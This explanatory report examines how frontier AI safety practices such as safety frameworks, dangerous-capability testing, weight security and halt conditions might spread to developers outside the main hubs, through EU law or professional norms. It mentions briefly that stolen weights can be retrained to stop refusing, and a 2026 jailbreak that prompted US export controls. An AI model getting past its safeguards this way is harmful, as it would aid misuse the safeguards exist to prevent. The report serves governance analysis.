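# How AI safety norms reach ambitious developers outside the major research hubs

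## Which developers and which safety practices are in question

Frontier AI safety practices are the rules and procedures that developers of the most capable AI models use to try to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Large AI companies have developed these practices since 2023. A typical company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, protects it from theft, and promises to withhold it if the safeguards are inadequate. Most of these practices began as voluntary promises, but the European Union and California have since made parts of them law.

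The practices developed in the few hubs where most frontier AI development and safety work happens: the San Francisco Bay Area, London, and the large Chinese clusters such as Beijing and Hangzhou. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. London has Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, one of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

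Non-hub developers are groups outside the major research hubs that train general-purpose models and aim either for the frontier, meaning the best that any model can do at the time, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. They work in Seoul, Abu Dhabi, Paris, Toronto, Bengaluru and Tokyo, among other places. It is much less clear whether they adopt the hubs' safety practices and, if so, through which channels and after how long a delay.

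### The main developers outside the hubs

Twelve groups matter most, and five of them were among the sixteen companies that signed the first international pledge on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Developer | Country | What it is | Original Seoul signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Start-up founded in 2023, known for publishing its models for download | Yes |
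| Cohere | Canada | Company founded in 2019 that sells models to businesses and governments | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Internet company that runs the country's main search portal | Yes |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | AI laboratory of the LG conglomerate, maker of the EXAONE models | No |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Mobile operator that trains its own language models | No |
| Upstage | South Korea | Start-up, maker of the Solar models | No |
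| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi technology group working on models and data centres | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's state-backed research institute, maker of the Falcon models | Yes |
| MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi university devoted to AI, which also trains large models | No |
| Sarvam | India | Bengaluru start-up building models for Indian languages | No |
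| BharatGen | India | Government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay | No |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Tokyo start-up founded by former Google researchers | No |

Many of these groups sell "sovereign" AI or receive support for it. A sovereign model is built at home, usually with state support, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Fortune (2026) described the wider movement as a search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology, with local companies and infrastructure and control over data. It named South Korea and the UAE among the countries pursuing such alternatives.

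AI developers described as sovereign can have foreign owners, as the deals of 2026 show. In September, Mistral AI announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had led the previous one. Other investors include the French public bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the chip designer NVIDIA and the Californian venture firm a16z.

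On 16 September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company, signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a start-up from Heidelberg, under the Cohere name and with headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval when it was signed. It is closer to a takeover than a merger of equals, since Cohere's shareholders would hold 90 per cent of the combined company, according to a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt cited by The Logic. Aleph Alpha had already given up building large language models, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* noted, so the deal does not remove a rival at the frontier. On 29 October Cohere (2026) announced the first close of a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars, but did not disclose how much it had raised. Sacra, an investor-research site, lists the German retail group Schwarz as the lead investor and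 the Government of Canada among the other new investors.

In South Korea, Upstage, a start-up that mainly trained language models, bought the operator of Daum, a mass-market web portal that competes with Naver's and on which Upstage can now deploy its models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Completes Acquisition of Daum Operator AXZ* dates the final contract to May 2026. The seller, the internet company Kakao, took Upstage shares instead of cash, and Digital Today reported industry estimates that Kakao's stake in Upstage is 15 to 25 per cent.

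### Smaller groups that say they aim at AGI

These companies are the best-known developers, but much smaller projects on the fringe of the field have long said outright that they want to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, tried twice to count them. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries.

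The number of listed AGI projects rose from 45 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, mostly because the researchers improved their search methods. They found projects for the first survey by reading the AGI field's own journal and conference proceedings, running keyword searches and following up leads. In 2020 they added Crunchbase (a database of start-ups), GitHub (where programmers share code) and tips from readers of the first survey. These additions produced 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the list. When the researchers recounted 2017 with the better methods, they got 70 projects instead of 45, so the real change over three years was from 70 to 72.

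Of the 72 projects, 32 were led from the United States, five from China, four from the UK and 29 (40 per cent) from other countries. Two had no known location. Country is a crude proxy for hub, because only 13 of the American projects were in California and 18 were in other states. At least 47 of the 72 were therefore outside California, the UK and China. The survey classes 30 projects as small, meaning roughly five full-time people or fewer, and only four as large: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne.

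Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects by what the projects said publicly about safety. A project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and "dismissive" if it argued that the worry was misguided. They counted 18 active projects, a quarter of the field, along with 12 moderate and 4 dismissive. For the other 38, they could find nothing either way. The researchers took this lack of public statements as a strong sign of widespread neglect, but granted that some projects may have attended to safety without saying so. A slightly larger share of purely corporate projects (19 of 42) than of purely academic ones (5 of 13) were active or moderate.

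The survey describes its count of 72 projects as a lower bound, since the search was mainly in English and used only public information. Six projects that existed in 2017 came to light only later, so its guess was that about six more were hidden in 2020. GCRI's summary of the survey repeats this caveat.

Both surveys are best treated as history, because they describe a different population from the one that matters in 2026. None of the twelve developers in the table appears among the 72 projects. None of those projects was led from South Korea, and the UAE does not appear at all. Some of today's developers did not exist yet. The surveys also excluded groups working only on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey individually. That exclusion was sensible in 2020, but it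 means that nobody can use these numbers to estimate how many serious AGI developers now work outside the hubs, or how many of those neglect safety.

The surveys also define AGI more loosely than many companies do. The authors point out that a system can be general without being especially clever. Companies that announce AGI as a goal usually mean a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work.

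### The practices, one at a time

A laboratory in Seoul that is training a new general-purpose model might worry that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each of the hubs' safety practices addresses part of that concern.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The developer writes these rules before it knows how the model will turn out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains a comparison of these frameworks called *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 version lists twelve companies that had published one, including Naver, G42 and Cohere.

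A **capability threshold** is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Thresholds usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR found thresholds of this kind in nine of the twelve frameworks.

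Developers need **dangerous-capability tests** to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In an uplift trial, novices attempt parts of a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and the testers compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate. The hard part is elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to full elicitation, and nine specify when or how often to test.

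**Weight security.** A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The laboratory in Seoul would therefore limit which employees can access the weights and would defend the weights against hackers, with stronger defences for more dangerous models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover this.

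A **halt condition** is a commitment to stop deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Under OpenAI's version, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight.

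**Outside review** means that people who don't work for the developer, such as staff at a specialist evaluator or an AI safety institute, check its tests or decisions. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but that count includes purely internal arrangements, so it overstates how many companies have committed to outside review.

In all of its counts, METR records only whether a document has a passage on the subject, so a vague sentence counts the same as a detailed procedure.

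Two technical ideas decide how these practices apply to a given developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP, that go into training a model. By a common rule of thumb it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens thus takes:

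6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Several laws use such figures to decide whom they cover. EU law puts extra safety duties on developers of "systemic-risk models", which are general-purpose models of especially high capability. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category. The model in the example would fall just below that threshold.

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Mistral has built its business around them, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba supply them worldwide. Other developers can train an open-weight model further to produce a derivative model. This lets a small team get close to the original's abilities for much less money than training from scratch would cost. Open weights also make the practices above harder to apply. Protecting weights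 from theft is pointless once they are public, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot recall the copies. Testing before release therefore matters more.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul pledge

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. On 21 May 2024, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Six had their headquarters outside the United States and China: Mistral, Cohere, Naver, G42, TII and Samsung Electronics. The UK government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025. METR counts four later signatories.

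The central promise had a deadline. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered undertakings, and they follow the early frameworks closely. Signatories promise to:

- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
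- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples
- say how they will keep risks below those thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- keep investing in their ability to do all this
- assign responsibility and resources for it inside the company
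- report publicly on how they are carrying it out
- explain what part outsiders play, if any

The promises are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. They also leave much room for judgement. Signatories may withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. Because the last undertaking includes the words "if any", a company can comply by explaining that it involves no outsiders.

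The definitions at the end matter most for developers outside the hubs, because they limit the commitments to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model trails the leaders by a year could sign in good faith and then argue that the duties to test and halt don't cover anything it has built. The duty to publish a framework is harder to escape because the opening sentence assigns it to all the signatories by name, but its stated purpose is still to show how they have handled their frontier models.

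The text defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. A smaller problem is that this definition does not seem to account for a signatory with one headquarters in Toronto and another in Berlin.

### Signing, publishing and practising

A company can adopt a safety practice at three levels. Signing means adding its name to a pledge such as the one made in Seoul. This takes little effort, and anyone can check it against the list of signatories. Publishing means issuing its own framework, which outsiders can read and compare with others. Practising means following the framework by running the tests, guarding the weights and delaying a release that fails.

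A company that has reached one level has not necessarily reached the next. METR notes that the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular domains of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophe, so two companies that have both published frameworks may have promised very different things. Practice is the hardest level to observe, and evidence for it has to come from test results, reports by outside evaluators, or a visibly delayed release. Conversely, a careful laboratory may run good tests and publish nothing, as some of the silent projects in GCRI's surveys may have done.

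Adoption lag is the time between a leading laboratory's first use of a safety practice and a given later developer's first use of it. Capability lag is the time between a leading laboratory's models first gaining an ability and the later developer's models gaining it. Slow adoption is less worrying when the capability lag is longer than the adoption lag. A signatory that published its first framework in February 2025, the deadline set at Seoul, met its commitment but had an adoption lag of about seventeen months relative to Anthropic.

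## The case that safety norms spread, by law or by professional ties

Companies often adopt rules made in distant places. Scholars have two main explanations, and under either one, safety practices that companies in San Francisco wrote for themselves could reach developers in Seoul or Abu Dhabi without a treaty. Legal scholars emphasize market access. A company that wants to sell in a strict jurisdiction has to comply there, and may then find it cheaper to comply everywhere. Sociologists and political scientists emphasize imitation, shared training and the wish for respect from peers.

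### How a strict market sets rules for everyone else

European rules affect which crops some American farmers plant and how Google stores its users' data. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named this influence after the city that houses the EU's main institutions. Bradford (2014) explains in *Exporting Standards* that foreign companies would often prefer a laxer rule but comply because losing their European customers would cost them more.

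Bradford sets five conditions for the effect:

- The market must be large compared with what the company earns elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese makers, who sold many, adapted to EU rules.
- The regulator must have the capacity to write workable rules and to punish or exclude companies that break them.
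- The rules must be strict. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere, so a laxer country's rule stops mattering.
- The targets must be inelastic, meaning that they can't easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules are, whereas investors can take their money to another financial centre.
- The company's product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that the company can't easily keep one standard for Europe and another for everywhere else.

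In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility matters most in the theory. Sometimes the reason a company can't divide its business by market is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although American regulators had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. For Google the reason was technical, since it could not easily isolate the data of its European users. Dow Chemical chose to make all its products to the EU's chemical standard because running two production lines costs more than running one. Some companies could cheaply offer different products in different markets but don't, because they would rather not tell other customers that Europeans get better protection.

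One jurisdiction's rules don't spread when a company can cheaply follow different rules in different places and nobody objects. For example, a company with staff in Europe follows European labour law there and pays lower wages elsewhere.

Bradford describes a de facto Brussels Effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe even though no law there requires it, and a de jure effect, in which other governments write similar rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because an exporter that has already paid to comply has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the same rules on domestic rivals. But Bradford finds that governments often don't copy the law, and that much of global business follows EU rules anyway, for example in privacy and food safety.

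### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the European Commission's draft AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would spread beyond the EU. They tentatively concluded that, for parts of the draft, companies would likely follow the EU's rules in other markets (a de facto effect) and other governments would likely adopt similar rules (a de jure effect). The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

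They were most confident in their prediction about big American technology companies that sell what the draft called "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that helps manage workers. These systems made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. The two researchers expected much less diffusion for credit scoring and government uses, because the suppliers tend to be local.

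They modelled the company's choice in two steps. It first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and if it stays, it decides whether to sell one version of its product or two. In simplified form, it sells the EU version everywhere when:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from selling the EU version outside Europe, and V₁ is the recurring cost of keeping that version compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding revenue and cost for a separate, laxer version. F is the fixed cost of making the laxer version satisfy other countries' rules, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions.

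An invented example shows how the company's choice depends on D, the cost of maintaining a second version. Suppose other countries have no rules of their own. Outside Europe, the laxer version would earn €20 million, and the EU version would earn €19 million but need €1 million of monitoring. If D is €3 million, the company makes €18 million there with the EU version alone and €17 million with two versions, so it sells the EU version everywhere. If D is only €1 million, it makes €19 million with two versions, so it keeps the laxer one for customers outside Europe.

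For AI, the size of D depends mainly on what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. If compliance requires a change at the start of development, for instance in the training data, the company has to build two systems in parallel. If a filter or label at the end is enough, a second version costs almost nothing. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, depending on whether compliance required early forking, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether the final law covered general-purpose models. The final law did cover them, under a category that legislators added after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

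One precedent for safety norms spreading by law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. A study of popular websites found that 58 per cent offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan, adopted similar laws. The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products is a less encouraging precedent. More than a dozen countries copied it, but it produced little litigation even in the EU, so the copies may have changed little in practice.

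Siegmann and Anderljung listed four ways other governments might come to copy EU regulation: voluntary imitation, negotiation in international bodies, lobbying by companies that already comply, and trade pressure. They considered trade pressure implausible for AI, and found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that had spread through corporate lobbying. Imitation seemed most likely in countries that are smaller than the US and China, need compatibility with the EU, and have no large AI companies to object. South Korea has several such companies, so by this reasoning it was not among the most likely imitators.

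### One imagined developer, condition by condition

A hypothetical company in Seoul has trained a general-purpose model. It earns 90% of its income from Korean ministries and manufacturers, and the rest from a few customers in Germany.

Market size is the weakest part of the argument here. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15 per cent or more of the global AI market, but the EU's share of this company's own sales is what matters to it. If compliance costs more than the German contracts bring in, the company can leave the EU market, just as the American carmakers could ignore the recycling directive. Developers of sovereign models often have a government as their main customer, which makes leaving easier. European revenue could matter even less in Abu Dhabi, where the state may pay for a model regardless of its sales.

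European law can still reach the company through its Korean customers, even if it has no customers in Europe. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study with evidence from four African countries, distinguishes direct legal duties from three other kinds of exposure: contracts, the need to show evidence of good governance to win European business, and scrutiny by supervisors or the public. A Korean carmaker that puts the model into cars for the German market might demand audit rights and safety documents from the developer.

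The argument is stronger on regulatory capacity. Ben Crum explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that a new AI Office in the European Commission has almost exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. But Crum expects many rounds of correspondence before any fine, and a company with no office in Europe might bet that the Commission will pursue larger companies first.

How strict the rules are depends on the model. If the company trained its model with less than 10^25 FLOP, the law would not presume that it owes the extra duties for severe risks, and the company would have little to adopt in its home country beyond paperwork. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Marco Almada (2025) doubts that the EU is necessarily the strictest regulator even where its rules apply, because it has limited powers over fundamental rights, so a company that satisfied the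 EU might still fail to meet another regulator's rules.

The company can't escape by moving its staff or servers, because the rules depend on where people use the model, and in that sense the target is inelastic. But its German customers can easily switch to a French or American model. Crum compares AI applications to plug-ins that users can swap with few side effects. Europeans will go on buying AI under strict rules, but not necessarily from a small Korean supplier whose prices have just gone up. EU compliance could also attract customers. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that buyers may treat it as a sign of quality, which would help an unknown developer more than it would help Google.

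Crum considers AI "far from non-divisible" because providers can easily tailor applications to different markets. His examples are cars, medical devices and phone apps, which are built on top of a model, but several frontier safety practices apply to the model itself. Once a company has tested its model for help with biological weapons, the result holds in every market. Weight security is even harder to divide by market, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will take it from the least protected server.

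Other practices are easy to apply in one market and not another. The company could turn on a filter for German users and leave it off at home. If a halt condition were met, it could withhold the model in Europe but still release it in Korea. It could also sell last year's model in Europe and keep the newest for domestic customers, which would leave the most capable system outside the rules. Publishing open weights removes most of these options, because people in Berlin can download a file within minutes of its being posted in Seoul. At best, the company could write a licence that forbids European use and hope that people obey it.

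### Whether it matters that few countries copied the AI Act

The usual objection to the Brussels Effect in AI is that other governments have not followed the EU's lead. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled in their legislatures when she wrote. Peru had passed laws that echo the EU's, but analysts doubted it could enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. South Korea borrowed the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency for its AI law but left out its heavy pre-launch inspections.

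Bologa's explanations include the Act's complexity, the high cost of compliance before a product earns anything, and timing, since the EU acted before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Almada adds that governments pursuing digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid the EU's model so they can develop their own. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that any decline will come from law-makers' over-confidence in the effect and their neglect of good regulatory practice.

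Supporters reply that companies can change their behaviour even if no foreign parliament acts, as they did with privacy and food safety. Bologa concedes that if a few technology giants find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications, their suppliers will adopt those specifications too. Even some opponents of the Brussels Effect believe it works. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank critical of such rules, complains in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that market-access conditions spread EU rules widely without giving the people affected any democratic say.

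This reply works for companies with a lot of European business but much less well for the imagined company in Seoul. A developer that sells only at home would have to follow a copied law, but a de facto effect gives it no reason to act. The shortage of copied laws therefore matters more for makers of sovereign models than for the large American companies that Siegmann and Anderljung mostly had in mind.

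Crum offers a different account, based on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which no single regulator sets the standard. Governments facing the same uncertain problem try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively. The EU left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to codes of practice that companies, academics and civil society groups help to write. Crum expects these participants to bring in ideas from outside Europe. If he is right, rules also spread from elsewhere to the EU, often through the experts who wrote the first voluntary frameworks.

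### Imitation, professions and the pressure to belong

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. Their article, *The iron cage revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), argues that the state and the professions have replaced competition as the main drivers of this convergence. They call the process isomorphism and divide it into three kinds of pressure.

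Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a major funder. The Brussels Effect resembles it, and so does a condition attached to a grant of computer chips, which requires neither a law nor European customers. The theory implies that the most dependent developers will adopt safety norms first, and as quickly as whoever they depend on demands. They will probably follow the norms in practice only as far as that body checks. A ministry that asks for a safety framework but never for test results may well receive only the framework.

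Mimetic pressure leads an organisation that doesn't know how to solve a problem to copy one that seems successful. Nobody can yet prove which safety procedures are adequate for a frontier model, so a new laboratory has good reason to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy as a template. This could happen within weeks, since anyone can read a published policy. The laboratory may also copy the document without the staff or equipment needed to carry it out. Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts the approved form but keeps it from affecting everyday technical work.

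Normative pressure comes from professions. People with the same training carry the same idea of good work from one employer to the next, and they meet at the same conferences. On this account, the first laboratories outside the hubs to adopt safety norms should be those that recruit researchers from the hubs or take advice from researchers there. Adoption would be slow because it depends on hiring, but it would be more likely to affect practice. An engineer who thinks releasing a model without testing it is bad engineering will want to run the tests even if the company never publishes a safety framework.

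None of this makes convergence inevitable. Jens Beckert points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) that DiMaggio and Powell did not mean to claim that the forces making organisations alike outweigh those driving them apart.

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) studied states, not companies, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", so breaking one brings disapproval as well as inconvenience. In their account, a norm's life cycle starts when committed people persuade a first group of states to adopt it. Other states may then join quickly in a cascade. Finally, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it, as with women's right to vote.

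Norms emerge slowly and need both a champion and an organisation. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. In frontier AI safety, METR might count as a champion, and the Seoul summit gave it and others a public platform.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely begins to cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed then. Another 48 or so followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic campaign. The ban on land mines spread much faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

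It also matters who joins. Some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France were critical to the norm against land mines because they produced them. That norm spread widely even though the United States stayed out. For frontier safety, the obvious critical members are the developers with the most capable models. A laboratory two years behind would raise the number of members but add little protection.

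The one-third rule may not apply to AI developers. Five of the twelve main developers outside the hubs signed the Seoul pledge at the start, which is more than a third. But the rule comes from states adopting laws and treaties, and signing a voluntary pledge is a much smaller step. Finnemore and Sikkink say they have no theory of why tipping happens at that point. It is also unclear which developers to include in the total.

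Finnemore and Sikkink argue that after the tipping point, states follow a norm because they want legitimacy, they want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them. They therefore expect states that are insecure about their standing to adopt new norms "most eagerly and thoroughly". One of their examples is Japan, which the political scientist Amy Gurowitz found more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less sure of its role as a political leader. A developer in Seoul or Abu Dhabi that wants the world to see it as a frontier laboratory is in a similar position, and if frontier laboratories publish safety frameworks, it can look more like one by publishing its own.

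A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms seem to do better, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people when a short causal chain links the act to the harm. A ban on land mines fits this description well, but frontier safety fits it only in part. A biological attack would certainly harm innocent people, but the chain from a skipped test in Abu Dhabi to such an attack is long and uncertain. Some norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed to reach one, although it had many of the same campaigners as the successful movement for women's suffrage.

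Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's strength separately from whether people follow it. One sign of a norm is that people who break it feel obliged to explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for keeping its landmines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done without a norm against them. A laboratory that publicly explains why it released a model without outside review is likewise acknowledging a norm. Compliance often takes further work. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the rules to their soldiers and publicised violations.

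### Telling the two views apart

A developer might publish a safety framework under either explanation, so the useful evidence is which developers do so and when. If market access drives adoption, developers with large European sales should move first, shortly before their legal duties begin, whether or not they know anyone in San Francisco. If professional ties drive it, adoption should follow the arrival of people from the hubs and have little to do with European revenue. Two developers in the same city make a good comparison because they are subject to the same domestic law but can have very different customers and staff.

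Developers below the legal thresholds are especially useful for telling whether law or something else spreads safety norms. If a company's model is too small for the strict duties and no European customers ask it for evidence, EU rules give it no reason to test for dangerous capabilities. If it runs serious tests anyway, a funder's demands or professional norms are the more likely cause. If it publishes a framework that closely resembles Anthropic's but can't produce any test results, it is more likely to be imitating Anthropic than responding to law or acting on professional conviction.

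Safety practices that differ by region would point to law rather than professional ties. A developer that withholds a model from Europe but releases it at home, or switches on a safeguard only for European users, is responding to the regulator, since a researcher who considers the model dangerous would object to releasing it anywhere.

The wording of a developer's safety framework is weak evidence of whether its norms spread by law or by professional ties. Even a framework full of terms from the AI Act may not show legal pressure, because companies and academics helped write the EU's codes of practice. Phrases that began in a laboratory's voluntary policy can therefore reach a developer in Seoul as European regulation.

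The clearest evidence would come if the legal pressure eased. According to Crum, the Commission considered pausing implementation of the AI Act in 2025 under pressure from the US government and European companies. If a regulator suspends a duty, companies that complied only to keep their customers have a reason to stop, while laboratories whose staff regard safety tests as part of doing the job properly should keep running them.

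## The case that safety norms stop short or fit badly outside the hubs

Companies that adopt another company's safety practices usually expect a benefit, such as European customers or the respect of other laboratories. Sceptics doubt that developers outside the hubs benefit enough to make adoption worthwhile. Some cite competition and the desire for national independence, because a developer that is behind has no time to spare and its government wants a working model above all else. Others think the norms address the worries of people in San Francisco and London, while developers elsewhere have different problems and far less money.

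### The price of safety for a developer that is behind

A fixed delay for safety testing takes up a larger share of a model's competitive life when the model goes out of date sooner. Suppose a company in Seoul has trained a model that will stay competitive for six months, until a free open-weight model overtakes it. Six weeks of dangerous-capability tests and repairs before release would use 23 per cent of that time. A leading laboratory whose model sells well for a year would lose only 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a well-organised company can shorten the delay by running some of the tests while it prepares the launch.

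Withholding a model entirely is a much bigger sacrifice, and a late developer can argue that it would achieve little. If American laboratories released comparable models a year ago, anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already turn to those. The argument fails when the earlier models have strong filters and the new one doesn't, because the new release then gives dangerous users something they lacked.

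A government that pays for a sovereign model has reasons to dislike some of these practices. It wants protection against being cut off by a foreign supplier, and a model that its maker won't release provides none. Outside review can look like another form of dependence if the most experienced evaluators are American or British. Open weights are attractive because nobody can take them back, which is also why they worry safety researchers.

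Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued for independence at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that every government and hospital running AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge less than two years earlier, so a company can hold this view and still promise to test its models, though that doesn't show whether it would stop a release.

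### The export controls of June 2026

Four months after Mensch's speech, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same underlying abilities. Fable has more safety filters and is for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

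The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique being used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

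The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the department also broke new ground by treating the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only model weights, and by treating remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

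The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

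After the episode, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity. All the companies Bove names in this effort are American.

### How officials used the episode

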